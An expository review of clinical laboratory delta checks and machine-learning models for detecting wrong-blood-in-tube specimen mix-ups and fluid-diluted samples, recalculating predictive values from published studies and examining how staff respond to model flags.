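Laboratories rarely learn of the mix-ups that a delta check misses, so Ovens and Naugler (2012) simulated mix-ups in *How useful are delta checks in the 21st century?* For each of five tests, they collected between 8,135 and 8,432 pairs of results from Calgary inpatients who had the test twice within 96 hours. A program swapped 1% of the second results between patients, making about 80 results wrong per test, and then applied six rules from older publications. They ran the program ten times and averaged the outcomes.

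The six rules use the four forms of delta check. The two forms that divide by time each have two sets of limits, A and B. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity, in percent.

| Test | Difference | Percentage | Difference per day, A | Difference per day, B | Percentage per day, A | Percentage per day, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 77.7 / 69.2 | 26.0 / 97.8 | 67.0 / 72.2 | 82.8 / 50.0 | 44.7 / 90.0 | 34.1 / 92.7 |
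| Sodium | 20.4 / 97.4 | 11.2 / 98.7 | 2.8 / 99.4 | 7.0 / 98.0 | 7.2 / 98.0 | 7.4 / 95.3 |
| Potassium | 10.2 / 98.5 | 18.6 / 93.6 | 1.1 / 99.5 | 3.2 / 98.6 | 3.2 / 98.7 | 4.1 / 96.3 |
| Chloride | 16.8 / 97.2 | 10.5 / 99.0 | 16.1 / 93.0 | 27.2 / 86.9 | 27.2 / 86.9 | 17.7 / 91.8 |
| Bicarbonate | 16.6 / 98.0 | 8.5 / 98.7 | 13.0 / 95.4 | 22.8 / 90.1 | 22.0 / 88.8 | 12.8 / 94.1 |

Only rules based on creatinine caught more than 30% of the mix-ups, and the most sensitive of them also flagged very many correct results. The limit for a plain difference in creatinine was 11 µmol/L (the paper prints mmol/L, evidently by mistake), and nearly a third of the correct pairs exceeded it. An example limit in Yenice's slides is eight times as wide, at 1.0 mg/dL (88 µmol/L).

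Some of the other rules were almost useless. The last potassium rule flagged 4.1% of the swapped results and 3.7% of the correct ones, so it did little better than picking results at random. The first sodium rule that divides the change by time allows up to 44.4 mmol/L per day. For samples taken a day apart, sodium would have to fall from 140 to below 96 to trigger it, so in practice it can flag only samples taken a few hours apart.

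The theory in the previous section works well for sodium. It predicts that a rule with 99% specificity will catch 13% of mix-ups, and the percentage rule caught 11.2% with a specificity of 98.7%. For creatinine, however, the percentage rule caught 26% of mix-ups, about half what the theory predicts, with a specificity of 97.8%. This is probably because creatinine varies much more in hospital patients than in healthy people. *Relationship between biological variation and delta check rules performance* also reports lower specificity in patients' records than the model predicted, and suggests that within-person variation differs from patient to patient.

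### The positive predictive value, recalculated

Ovens and Naugler also calculated the PPV of what they called the best delta check, which combined the highest sensitivity, 82.8%, with a specificity of 99.4% from a different rule. With one mix-up per 1,000 results, the PPV was 12.1%, but no rule in their study performs that well. The sensitivity came from a creatinine rule with a specificity of only 50.0%, and the specificity came from a sodium rule that caught just 2.8% of mix-ups.

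One actual rule uses the plain difference in creatinine. Among 100,000 results that include 100 mix-ups, it would flag 77.7% of the mix-ups, or about 78, and 30.8% of the 99,900 correct results, or about 30,769. Its PPV would be 78/30,847, or about 0.25%, roughly a fiftieth of the published figure.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV at 1 mix-up per 1,000 | False flags per mix-up found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
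| Published "best" combination | 82.8% | 99.4% | 12.1% | 7 |
| Creatinine, percentage | 26.0% | 97.8% | 1.2% | 85 |
| Sodium, difference | 20.4% | 97.4% | 0.8% | 127 |
| Sodium, difference per day (A) | 2.8% | 99.4% | 0.5% | 214 |
| Creatinine, difference | 77.7% | 69.2% | 0.25% | 396 |
| Creatinine, difference per day (B) | 82.8% | 50.0% | 0.17% | 603 |

The highest PPV among the 30 combinations of test and rule is 1.2%. The correction therefore strengthens Ovens and Naugler's conclusion that the PPV of delta checks is very low, but it undermines one piece of support for their model. They noted that their PPV of 58% at a mix-up rate of 1% was comparable to the 50% in an older study, but at that rate the creatinine percentage rule has a PPV of only about 11%.

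The published limits were also reported to be close to the optimum for each test. That optimum is usually calculated by weighting sensitivity and specificity equally, which makes little sense when correct results outnumber mix-ups by a thousand to one. For creatinine, the percentage rule misses about three-quarters of mix-ups, but its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged results that are mix-ups, is nearly five times that of the difference rule.

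The simulation may overstate how well delta checks work, for two reasons. The program swapped results between random inpatients, while real mix-ups often involve neighbours on the same ward, who may have similar illnesses. Also, every patient in the data had a recent earlier result. In Barcelona, only 63% of inpatients' creatinine results had an earlier result from the previous year to compare with. If Calgary were similar, the difference rule would catch about half of all creatinine mix-ups, not 78%.

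Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro tested their limits on 43 real errors, 12 of them mislabelled samples. Creatinine exceeded its limits in 10 of the 12 and sodium in 5, which is consistent with creatinine's lower index of individuality. MCV has an even lower index but exceeded its limits in only 4, though 12 samples are too few to conclude much from. Staff had already noticed all 43 errors while reviewing results. The study would therefore seldom have included mix-ups between patients with similar values, so the true sensitivity is probably lower.

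### Time windows and wards

A delta check also needs a maximum age for the earlier result. The Croatian recommendations are two to five days for routine chemistry tests in hospitals and much longer in primary care. Ford (2015) reports that most of the 49 laboratories in one study used a maximum of five to seven days. The usual argument for a short window is that it gives a patient's condition less time to change.

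That argument is weak. Tan, Markus and Loh (2020), in *Impact of delta check time intervals on error detection capability*, examined 44 tests, with intervals from one day to one year between results. They set the limits at 90% specificity and shuffled the results to imitate mix-ups. For nearly all the tests, they found no evidence that the interval affected the true-positive or false-positive rate. A longer window would let the laboratory check more patients. Short windows do have a practical advantage, as Rimac and colleagues point out. Staff investigating a flag should also examine the earlier sample, which the laboratory keeps only for a limited time.

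The type of patient matters more. Dialysis removes creatinine, urea and potassium from the blood within hours, so a limit that suits a surgical ward will flag many correct results from dialysis patients. *Delta Checks Checkup* (Kampfrath, 2017) describes separate limits for renal and other wards at Santa Clara Valley Medical Center in California. Applying the tighter non-renal limits to renal patients doubled the number of flags. Using the wider renal limits on other wards would risk missing errors.

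*Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood* (Sufrate-Vergara, Moreno-Parro and colleagues, 2026) reports weekly blood measurements over 12 weeks from 18 stable dialysis patients and 26 healthy people. Within-person variation in potassium was 6.8% in the patients and 4.0% in the healthy group. Using the study's imprecision figures and z = 2.58, the RCV is about 28% for the patients and 20% for the healthy group. At each group's median potassium, these percentages correspond to changes of 1.3 and 0.8 mmol/L.

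Even 28% is probably too narrow for a renal ward. The researchers always took blood before the midweek dialysis session, so their figures leave out the sharp fall that dialysis causes. The patients also differed so much from one another that the researchers advise against using an average of their within-person variation. The median age was 78 for the patients and 35 for the healthy people, so kidney disease may not explain the whole difference between the groups.

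Delta check limits that work in one hospital may fail in another. In *What limits should I use for my delta checks?*, Straseski cites a simulation in which delta checks on haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, performed poorly in a hospital focused on cancer and transplants. *Optimized Delta Check Rules for Detecting Misidentified Specimens in Children* reports that, across 57 tests, even optimised limits had an accuracy of only 0.50 to 0.81 at detecting mix-ups in children.

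The main guideline on the subject is EP33, from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute. It covers choosing tests, setting limits, investigating flags and evaluating the whole programme. The second edition, *Use of Delta Checks in the Medical Laboratory* by Astles, Ladwig and Johnson (2023), was a limited revision of the 2016 edition. For most tests it adopts updated estimates of biological variation endorsed by the European laboratory federation, and recalculates the indices of individuality. It drops four tests, including total cholesterol, from one table because the federation lists no valid current estimates for them.

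New estimates can change which tests look suitable. The older figures that Jonker and colleagues quote for sodium give an index of 0.86, twice the index from their own figures.

### Whether to keep delta checks

Ovens and Naugler doubted that delta checks were still worth the work, and expected barcodes on samples to make mix-ups rarer and lower the PPV further. Mislabelled samples were also rare among actual flags. *Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017) covers 4,505 testing episodes from the 49 laboratories, each with at least one delta flag. Staff found 12 mislabelled samples, or about one in 375 episodes. This is close to the recalculated figure of about one in 400 for the creatinine difference rule. The match is partly a coincidence, because the laboratories used many different tests and limits.

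The real number of mix-ups was probably higher, because staff did not investigate every flag. According to Ford, they also examined the current sample 36 times as often as the previous one, although the previous sample was involved in 23.8% of the problems they identified. If a mix-up goes unnoticed, the patient's next correct result may trigger a flag, and staff who look only at the new sample will find nothing wrong.

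The best argument for keeping delta checks is that they find errors other than mix-ups. The same staff identified 77 samples with interference, 62 with contamination and 51 with clots. Altogether, about 5% of the episodes involved a problem with the sample or the measurement, many times the share that involved a mix-up. Kampfrath writes that the most common true positives are now samples that are too small, contain infusion fluid or came in the wrong type of tube.

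For these errors, the ranking of tests is almost reversed. Ford reports that investigations found a problem behind 14% of potassium flags and 11.9% of sodium flags, but only 2.5% of creatinine flags. A patient's sodium hardly varies, so a sudden change is suspicious, even though sodium is a poor guide to whose blood is in the tube. In Barcelona, glucose exceeded its limits in 21 of 31 samples contaminated with infusion fluid but in only 3 of the 12 mislabelled ones. A laboratory that dropped sodium and potassium because they rarely reveal mix-ups would lose two of its better rules for finding bad samples. These rules partly duplicate other checks, however, since the optical measurement already detects burst cells.

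Combining tests is another possible improvement, though in Ovens and Naugler's preliminary analyses, combinations were only marginally more sensitive than creatinine alone. *An approach to optimize delta checks in test panels* warns that each added rule brings more false positives, so the gain depends on how a model weighs the tests.

Supporters also value delta checks for finding real changes in patients. The review *Delta Checks in the clinical laboratory* gives the examples of creatinine in acute kidney injury, troponin in chest pain and rapid changes in sodium that can damage the brain. A real change is a good reason to alert a doctor but a poor reason to hold the result. Yenice adds that the doctor will often know about the change already. It therefore seems sensible to use wide limits to hold results that are likely to be wrong, and separate limits that only trigger a message to the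 ward.

A correct flag also achieves nothing if staff follow it up badly. In a case that Yenice describes, someone drew a patient's blood sample from the wrong person, and delta checks flagged several of the chemistry and blood-count results. Staff phoned the ward about the MCV, confirmed the chemistry results and released everything. The patient, who had no earlier blood group on record, then received two units of blood and had a transfusion reaction.

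Measuring the same tube again could not have revealed this error, because the tube would still have contained the other person's blood. Yet retesting was among the most common responses in the 49 laboratories, which did it in a median of 25% of episodes. A fresh sample can reveal the error, but most patients who give one will do so unnecessarily. In the study, 69.4% of the new samples that staff collected triggered the delta check again.

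## Models that compare several tests at once, and the staff who review them

When a tube holds another patient's blood, every result from that tube belongs to the other patient. A single-test delta check uses one result at a time, so it misses a mix-up in which each result has changed by a plausible amount. A program that compares all the results together may still catch it. Graham (2024) explains in *A machine learning approach to protect patients from blood tube mix ups* that even an ordinary blood count gives such a program many results to compare, because it covers red cells, platelets, haemoglobin and several kinds of white cell.

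### How small changes add up

Suppose a laboratory measures ten substances in a patient's blood on Monday and again on Tuesday, and each result changes by 1.6 standard deviations of the changes usual in correct pairs. A delta check that flags 1% of correct pairs has a limit of 2.58 standard deviations, so all ten results pass. But ten such changes at once are unusual. If the substances vary independently and follow normal distributions, the sum of the squared changes exceeds 23.2 in only 1% of correct pairs. Here the sum is 10 × 1.6², or 25.6.

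Sodium alone catches only about 13% of mix-ups at 99% specificity, but ten independent tests as weak as sodium would together catch about 64% at the same specificity. With the variations that Rimac and colleagues give for sodium, a mix-up multiplies the variance of the change by (0.5² + 0.7²)/0.5², or 2.96. For mix-ups, the limit of 23.2 is therefore equivalent to 23.2/2.96, or 7.8, and a sum of ten squares exceeds 7.8 in 64% of cases.

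Real tests are not independent, and two tests that always move together carry little more information than one. But a pair that normally moves together and suddenly doesn't is very suspicious. The Mahalanobis distance, D, takes account of both facts:

D² = (d − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (d − m)

Here d is the list of changes between the two samples and m is the average change in correct pairs. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each test varies and how strongly each pair of tests moves together. For two tests whose changes average zero, the formula becomes

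D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the changes in standard deviations and r is the correlation between them.

Haemoglobin and the red cell count usually rise and fall together, because red cells carry the haemoglobin. With an assumed correlation of 0.9, D² is 2.4 if both rise by 1.5 standard deviations, far below 9.2, the value that 1% of correct pairs exceed. If haemoglobin rises by 1.5 standard deviations and the red cell count falls by the same amount, D² is 45. Neither change alone would trigger a delta check, but the amount of haemoglobin in each of a person's red cells rarely rises that much overnight.

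Running a separate delta check on each test is a poor substitute for comparing the tests together, because the false flags add up. *An approach to optimize delta checks in test panels* proposes reducing these by holding a panel only if a certain number of its tests fail. With this rule, specificity was above 90%, but sensitivity was only 25 to 45% across four common panels, and some single tests did better on their own. Counting failures discards most of the information, since a change just inside the limit counts the same as no change.

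Adding up the sizes of the changes keeps more of the information. Yamashita, Ichihara and Miyamoto (2013), in *A novel weighted cumulative delta-check method*, transformed each test's results to fit a bell curve, put them on a common scale, and took a weighted sum of the changes. Laboratories were slow to adopt such methods. Rheem and Lee, in *The Multi-Item Univariate Delta Check Method*, accepted that multi-test checks were better but thought technical difficulties made them hard to use in practice.

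### Classifiers trained on simulated mix-ups

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a set of changes is, but treatments such as dialysis can make correct results very unusual. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, learns from examples of both mix-ups and correct pairs, so in principle it can learn which unusual combinations point to another person's blood and which are common in treated patients.

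Confirmed mix-ups are too rare to train a model on. Farrell, a chemical pathologist at Liverpool Hospital in Sydney, said in a 2023 podcast that finding a handful in a year is a good result for laboratory staff. Researchers therefore make artificial mix-ups by swapping results between patients, which can give a model tens of thousands to train on. They usually swap results in half of the pairs, instead of the 1% that Ovens and Naugler used.

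G2 Intelligence's *AI May Cut 'Wrong Blood in Tube' Errors* (2018) describes an early experiment of this kind by Rosenbaum and Baron, with 11 chemistry tests on hospital inpatients. Their best model was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two categories. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen mix-up a higher score than a randomly chosen correct pair, was 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5. Creatinine and urea, the best single tests, each had an AUC of 0.84. At 80% sensitivity, the model's specificity was 96%, compared with 74% for creatinine and 66% for urea.

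Rosenbaum and Baron reported a PPV of 52%, which looks far better than anything a delta check achieves. But it depends on how common mix-ups were in their test data. We can work this out by turning the PPV formula around:

base rate / (1 − base rate) = (0.52 / 0.48) × (0.04 / 0.80) = 0.054

The base rate was therefore about one mix-up in every 20 samples. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the model would correctly flag 0.08% of all samples and wrongly flag 4.0%, for a PPV of 2.0%. Creatinine alone would have a PPV of 0.3%. The model improves on creatinine alone, but staff would still investigate about 50 flagged samples to find one mix-up.

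Rosenbaum and Baron also ran the model on live results. It flagged 217 samples, and they read the health records of 23 of the patients (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024, *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)*). Dialysis and similar circumstances explained most of the flags, which is roughly what one would expect from a PPV of 2%. Rosenbaum and Baron said the model would still give staff fewer samples to review than the existing delta checks did.

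In *A highly accurate delta check method using deep learning* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2021), most of the gain in accuracy came from combining tests rather than from machine learning. The researchers trained models on 22 blood-count measurements from one Beijing hospital and tested them at another that used a different make of analyser. Half of the pairs of results were artificial mix-ups. Single tests classified 58 to 78% of pairs correctly with the best possible limits on the difference or percentage change. A revised version of Yamashita's weighted sum reached 90.9%, and the best neural network reached 93.1%.

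These accuracies are probably too high for hospital patients in general. Zhou and colleagues excluded people over 60, removed outlying results and then dropped about 3% of the most extreme changes. These exclusions removed many of the very sick patients whose correct results look like mix-ups.

Small differences in accuracy also matter more when errors are rare. In *Highly accurate and explainable detection of specimen mix-up*, Mitani, Doi and colleagues (2020) used 15 tests and compared each patient's latest sample with the three before it. Their model had an AUC of 0.998. Lorde and colleagues report that the weighted sum had an AUC of 0.982 on the same data, but its PPV was 2.0%, compared with 43.5% for the model. Ordinary delta checks had a PPV of 0.4%. Mitani's model requires four full sets of results from the same patient, which many patients will never have.

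### Five suspicious samples a week

Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial mix-ups. Farrell, Makuni and colleagues (2023) report the best test on real ones, a 22-week trial in a public hospital laboratory, in *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection of "Wrong Blood..." Errors*. Their model used extreme gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They chose a model that could handle missing values because earlier models could not, which made those models unsuitable for routine use.

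In earlier simulations, the best model had a sensitivity and specificity of about 99%. Farrell puts the real rate of mix-ups at around 0.03%, and at that rate only 3% of the model's flags would be real mix-ups (its positive predictive value, or PPV). The researchers therefore needed a much stricter flagging criterion.

At the end of each week, they ranked all the blood counts by the model's estimated probability of a mix-up and investigated the top five. For each one, the laboratory determined the blood group of both the current and the previous sample. It also compared a wider set of inherited markers on the red cells, since two patients may well share a blood group. If the blood groups or markers differed, the samples had come from different people.

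The model ranked 38,187 blood counts that had already passed the laboratory's routine checks. The laboratory investigated 110 flagged samples and found 12 mix-ups, a positive predictive value of 10.9%. With so few samples, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 6 to 18%. The other 98 flags were false, so the specificity was about 99.7%. According to Farrell, the model found mix-ups at six times the rate of standard procedures, which suggests that routine checks would have found about two in the same period.

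A budget makes the workload predictable, because staff investigate five samples every week whatever the model's scores. But the number of flags does not change with the number of errors. If a ward mislabelled ten tubes in one day, at least five would go unflagged, and in a week without mix-ups all five flags would be false.

Investigating a fixed number of samples each week also limits the PPV. If only 12 mix-ups had occurred in the 22 weeks, even a perfect model would have had a PPV of 10.9%, because the laboratory would still have investigated 110 samples. The 10.9% therefore depends partly on the decision to check five samples a week instead of, say, two.

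Sensitivity is unknown, because nobody checked the blood groups of the other 38,077 samples. It depends on how many mix-ups they contained.

| Assumed rate of mix-ups after routine checks | Mix-ups among 38,187 samples | Share that the model found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 per 1,000 (the model missed none) | 12 | 100% |
| 1 per 1,000 | 38 | 31% |
| 3.17 per 1,000 | 121 | 10% |

The last rate is a pilot study's estimate of undetected mix-ups, cited in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, by Sürmeli and colleagues. The first row is hard to believe, since it would mean that the model ranked every mix-up in the top five for its week. Farrell's mix-up rate of 0.03% is therefore probably too low for this hospital.

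Randomly checking unflagged samples would give an estimate of sensitivity, but it would require testing many samples. If the true mix-up rate were 1 per 1,000, 26 mix-ups would remain among the unflagged samples, and testing 1,000 of those samples at random would find fewer than one mix-up on average.

A weekly list is also too late for patient care, because the doctors have already received the results. For real-time use, the researchers proposed two fixed thresholds. The more sensitive one has a PPV of just over 10%. The stricter one flags only 4 samples in 10,000, has a PPV of 60% and finds three-quarters of the mix-ups that the other finds. In the trial, the stricter threshold would have flagged about 15 samples, of which about 9 would have been mix-ups.

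These figures imply that the next 95 or so flags contained only three more mix-ups, or about one in 32. A transfusion department might find those extra flags worth reviewing but a busy blood-count laboratory might not, and Farrell suggests the two thresholds for these two kinds of user. The 60% figure is very uncertain because it rests on about 15 flags, and because the researchers appear to have chosen the threshold using the same few mix-ups they then used to measure its performance.

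### Newer models and the choice of threshold

Graham and colleagues built a similar model at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They trained it on data in which half of the pairs were mix-ups, created by swapping results between children who had blood counts at about the same time in the same department. The model classified about 97% of pairs correctly in data with the same proportion of mix-ups. When they tested it on data in which mix-ups were rare, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that its positive predictive value (PPV) ranged from 0.01 to 0.67 or 0.75, depending on the threshold and on whether the blood count included separate white cell types.

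The low end of that range is expected because mix-ups are rare. Graham and Master (2025), in the podcast *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood...*, use a rate of 1 mix-up in 3,500 samples. At that rate, a model with 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity would have a PPV of 0.9%. To choose a threshold, the team asked clinical colleagues how often an alert would have to be correct for them to take it seriously, and they said about 20%. Graham says the model reached a PPV of 20% with few or no missed errors. That is encouraging, but a test set in which errors are rare may contain too few of them to measure sensitivity well.

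Sürmeli and colleagues studied which tests matter most, using almost 800,000 samples from a German hospital. They trained a random forest on every combination of nine blood-count measurements. The best single measurement was average red cell size (MCV), with an AUC of 0.89. Adding variation in red cell size (RDW) raised this to 0.94. Six measurements gave an AUC of 0.98, and further ones added almost nothing. MCV and RDW both have a low index of individuality, so the index is still a good guide to which tests matter most when a model combines them.

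The same study helps explain why some mix-ups go undetected. When the researchers plotted the changes, correct pairs formed a tight cluster, and mix-ups were scattered widely around it. But some mix-ups lay in the middle of the cluster, probably because the two patients had very similar blood. No threshold can catch those without also flagging a great many correct results.

Rosenbaum and Baron's model needed all 11 tests twice within 36 hours. To cover more patients, Jackson and Cervinski (2020), in *Development and characterization of neural network-based multianalyte delta checks*, trained separate neural networks for common test panels and for intervals of up to ten days between samples. The most accurate network used 14 tests, but for the shortest intervals it applied to less than 1% of their sample pairs. A network for a common panel of eight tests was less accurate but covered 19% of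 the pairs. They also built a network that accepted any combination of tests, but it generally did no better than the networks for fixed panels and often did worse.

Published PPVs are hard to compare because each study assumes a different base rate. The table shows four of them recalculated for a base rate of 1 mix-up per 1,000 samples.

| Tests in the model | Sensitivity | Base rate in the study | PPV in the study | PPV at 1 per 1,000 |
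|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 chemistry tests (Rosenbaum and Baron) | 80% | about 5% | 52% | 2% |
| 8 chemistry tests (Jackson and Cervinski) | 50% | 0.5% | 42% | 12% |
| 9 blood-count tests (Sürmeli) | 80% | 0.5% | 17% | 4% |
| 9 blood-count tests (Sürmeli) | 50% | 0.5% | 34% | 9% |

None of these PPVs reaches the 20% that the clinicians in Philadelphia wanted. Lowering the German model's sensitivity from 80% to 50% more than doubles its PPV, but the model then misses half of the mix-ups. Sürmeli and colleagues doubt that their PPVs are high enough for routine use.

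A model by Tortosa-Carreres and colleagues, which Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad also discuss, has better evidence in one respect. The researchers validated it on two outside groups of hospital patients in which 5% of the samples were mix-ups, half of them real. Sensitivity was at least 90% and specificity was 98 to 99%, which gives a PPV of at least 70% at a base rate of 5%. At 1 per 1,000, the PPV would be roughly 4 to 8%. The real mix-ups had also already been discovered, and may be easier to detect than those that haven't been. The model outperformed a method based on the Mahalanobis distance, but only in data from the hospital group used to develop the model.

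Undetected mix-ups in the data can also make models look worse than they are. Jackson and Cervinski treated every original pair as correct, but some were surely unnoticed mix-ups. Their eight-test network flagged about 0.35% of the supposedly correct pairs. If 3.17 per 1,000 of these pairs were mix-ups and the network caught half of them, they would make up nearly half of its apparent false flags. The mix-up rate comes from a different hospital, so this only indicates how large the effect could be.

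Excluding some patients from a study causes an error in the opposite direction. Sürmeli and colleagues excluded samples from the 90 days after a blood transfusion, because donated red cells alter the measurements the model relies on. Many hospital patients receive transfusions, and they are among the patients most endangered by a mix-up.

Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad found that, as of October 2026, many uses of AI in clinical chemistry still rested mainly on past data or on validation within a single institution. One obstacle is the work needed to run a model on results in real time, which the hospital's IT department told Farrell would take a great deal of time and money. Farrell also didn't know whether another laboratory could use the model as it was or would have to retrain it. The Philadelphia study shows that the method works elsewhere, but its researchers trained a new model on their own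 patients.

### When staff overrule the model

Flags from a model usually go to a person, on the assumption that human judgement will filter out the false ones. Farrell tested this assumption with laboratory staff in New South Wales.

In the first experiment in Farrell (2021), *Identifying mislabelled samples*, staff working without help reviewed 500 pairs of results for sodium, potassium, chloride, bicarbonate, urea and creatinine. Half of the pairs in the data were artificial mix-ups. Staff classified 77.8% correctly, while eight models scored between 86.5% for a simple decision tree and 92.1% for a neural network. AHRQ PSNet's *Machine learning models outperform manual result review* describes a later study in which models also did better than staff on blood counts.

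In the second experiment in Farrell (2021), *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?*, 51 volunteers reviewed 510 pairs with the neural network's prediction and percentage confidence shown beside the results. The volunteers had a median of ten years' experience checking such results and knew that the model was about 92% accurate.

| | Staff with the model's prediction | Model alone |
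|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 92.5% |
| Sensitivity | 73.7% | 90.6% |
| Specificity | 88.6% | 94.5% |

The volunteers would have been much more accurate if they had accepted every prediction. Their accuracy was not significantly higher than that of staff without a model, and neither seniority nor experience made a difference.

We calculate from the published figures that the model was right on 472 pairs and wrong on 38, and that staff overruled 8 of the wrong predictions (21%) and about 66 of the correct ones (14%). The difference between those rates is small enough that it could be due to chance. Even if the staff's doubts carried some information, correct predictions were 12 times as common as wrong ones, so only 8 of about 74 overrulings were justified. Overruling an accurate model has a low positive predictive value, as a delta check does, because errors are rare.

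In Farrell's data, letting the model decide the clear cases and passing the doubtful ones to staff would have reduced accuracy. Farrell divided the pairs into five groups by the model's confidence, and staff were less accurate than the model in every group, including the one in which it was least confident. The pairs that were hard for the model were also hard for people, since both had the same six results to go on.

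*Explainability does not improve biochemistry staff trust in artificial intelligence-based decision support* (2022) used 1,590 sets of results to test whether staff would overrule the model less often if they knew the reasons for its predictions. Half of the volunteers saw each prediction with an explanation produced by a second algorithm. They agreed with the model 83.3% of the time, against 81.8% for those who saw only the prediction, and the difference was not significant. Agreement is an imperfect measure, because a good explanation should also help people to recognise a wrong prediction. The explanations did not help with this either, since accuracy, sensitivity and specificity were the same in both groups.

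These experiments have serious limits as a guide to laboratory work because half of the pairs were mix-ups, whereas in practice perhaps one sample in 1,000 is. At that rate, the PPV in the second experiment would be 1.6% for the neural network and 0.6% for staff using it, both too low to be a workable basis for rejecting samples. The model ranked pairs better than people did, but the experiment does not show that a laboratory should act on the model's output alone.

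The volunteers also had only the patient's age and sex, the collection times and the results, with no diagnosis, treatment record or tube. In Rosenbaum and Baron's live run, reading the patients' records explained most of the flags. Farrell acknowledges the lack of context, and adds that some volunteers may have treated the task as a contest with the model. They also had no training in using its predictions. Farrell proposes that the model alone do the flagging, and that staff check the label, speak to whoever drew the blood and arrange further tests.

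### Confirming a mix-up with different evidence

As with autoverification rules, agreement with staff is a weak standard for judging a model. Lorde and colleagues describe a neural network by Demirci and colleagues that decided whether chemistry results were fit to release. Judged against specialists' routine decisions on 3,829 samples, the network seemed to catch only 27.8% of invalid results. The specialists then reexamined the disagreements without time pressure and concluded that 127 results they had accepted were invalid, which raised the network's measured sensitivity to 91%. That figure is probably too high, because the specialists did not reexamine results that both they and the network had accepted.

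A blood group is better evidence than a second opinion because it doesn't depend on the results that raised the suspicion. It also stays the same except in unusual circumstances, such as after a transfusion or a bone-marrow transplant, whereas a patient's creatinine can double overnight. In Farrell's trial, the laboratory could run the blood-group test on tubes it already had. The 98 false flags therefore meant extra laboratory work but no extra blood draws, which makes a PPV of 11% much easier to accept.

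The strength of the evidence depends on how often unrelated people share the markers being compared. Suppose a flagged sample has an 11% chance of being a mix-up, and one in four pairs of unrelated patients share a blood group. If the two samples have different groups, a mix-up is almost certain. If they have the same group, the chance falls only to about 3%, which is still about 30 times a base rate of 1 per 1,000. With a set of markers that only one pair in 50 shares, a match lowers the chance to about 0.2%. This is why the trial used a wider set of red-cell markers.

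Sürmeli and colleagues point out several difficulties with confirmation in routine work. The laboratory may have thrown away the previous sample, and without it or an earlier blood group on record, staff have nothing to compare. Other tests from the same visit may not help, because staff might have mislabelled only one of several tubes. A doctor may be able to say whether the patient's condition explains a dramatic change, but probably not a subtle one. If the laboratory runs a fresh sample through the same model, the second result has the same weaknesses as the first.

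Staff also can't tell from a mismatch alone which of the two samples is wrong, and rejecting the correct one would leave the error in the patient's record. To find out, they need a third sample or a reliable earlier blood group result.

The hospital in Philadelphia checked its model without confirming each flag, by comparing results from before and after a change in how staff drew blood. Some years earlier, the hospital had started requiring them to scan barcodes on both the patient and the tube. If the model was detecting real mix-ups, it should find fewer after that change. Graham and Master report that it predicted mix-ups at about the published rate in the older data and none in the first data from after the change. With more data, the later rate was above zero but still clearly lower than the earlier one. Other changes at the hospital could have contributed, and staff cannot tell from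 the comparison which flags were right. But if the model had merely been picking out very sick patients, scanning would probably not have reduced the number it flagged.

Barcodes do not prevent every mix-up. IVTeam's *Wrong blood in tube error* summarises an international case series by Dunbar, Kaufman and colleagues, which includes 43 mix-ups where staff had not used an available electronic identification system or had used it incorrectly. The researchers suggest that hospitals with such systems might also require a check sample, a second tube whose blood group must match the first before a transfusion. This protects new patients, whom the models cannot help because there are no earlier results to compare.

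## Diluted blood samples and unnecessary transfusions

Blood from the right patient, in a correctly labelled tube, can still lead to an unnecessary transfusion if infusion fluid has diluted it. This happens when staff draw blood from a catheter through which fluid is running, or from the same arm downstream of one. The fluid contains no blood cells. If it makes up a fraction f of the sample, haemoglobin and every cell count fall in the same proportion:

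measured value = (1 − f) × true value

Suppose a patient has a haemoglobin of 8.0 grams per decilitre (g/dL), and 14% of the sample is infusion fluid. The analyser reports 0.86 × 8.0, or about 6.9 g/dL. A platelet count of 200 becomes 172, and a white cell count of 7.0 becomes 6.0. In the next uncontaminated sample, all three return to their true values. Shean, Maucione and Spies call this an "anomaly-with-resolution" pattern in *Intravenous fluid-induced specimen contamination and detection strategies in clinical laboratories* (2025).

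Until that next sample, the doctor sees only the fall, which looks like bleeding. A bleeding patient loses all kinds of blood cells, and the fluid that replaces the lost blood dilutes the cells that remain. Infusions can also dilute the blood of a patient who isn't bleeding. Shean and colleagues cite a study in which a litre of saline significantly lowered patients' haemoglobin and white cell counts.

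The error in the example matters because it crosses a threshold for treatment. Guidelines from AABB, an American association of blood banks, advise against transfusing stable adults in hospital until their haemoglobin falls to 7 g/dL, according to MPOG's *Perioperative Transfusion Stewardship* (2026). Doctors largely follow this practice. *Transfusion probability as an alternative measure of lab-guided medical decision-making* (Risk, Callum and colleagues, 2025) covers 525,032 admissions in Ontario. Patients received red cells within 24 hours after 76.2% of haemoglobin results between 6.0 and 6.9 g/dL, but after only 4.5% of those between 8.0 and 8.9. The error in the example moved the patient's result from the higher range to the lower one.

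The checks described so far would often miss a diluted sample. A haemoglobin of 6.9 is common in hospitals, so a limit check passes it, and a delta check has to allow for real drops caused by bleeding. When the true value is closer to the transfusion threshold, less fluid is enough to push the result below it. Shean and colleagues note that 5% fluid in the sample would lower a haemoglobin of 7.2 to about 6.8.

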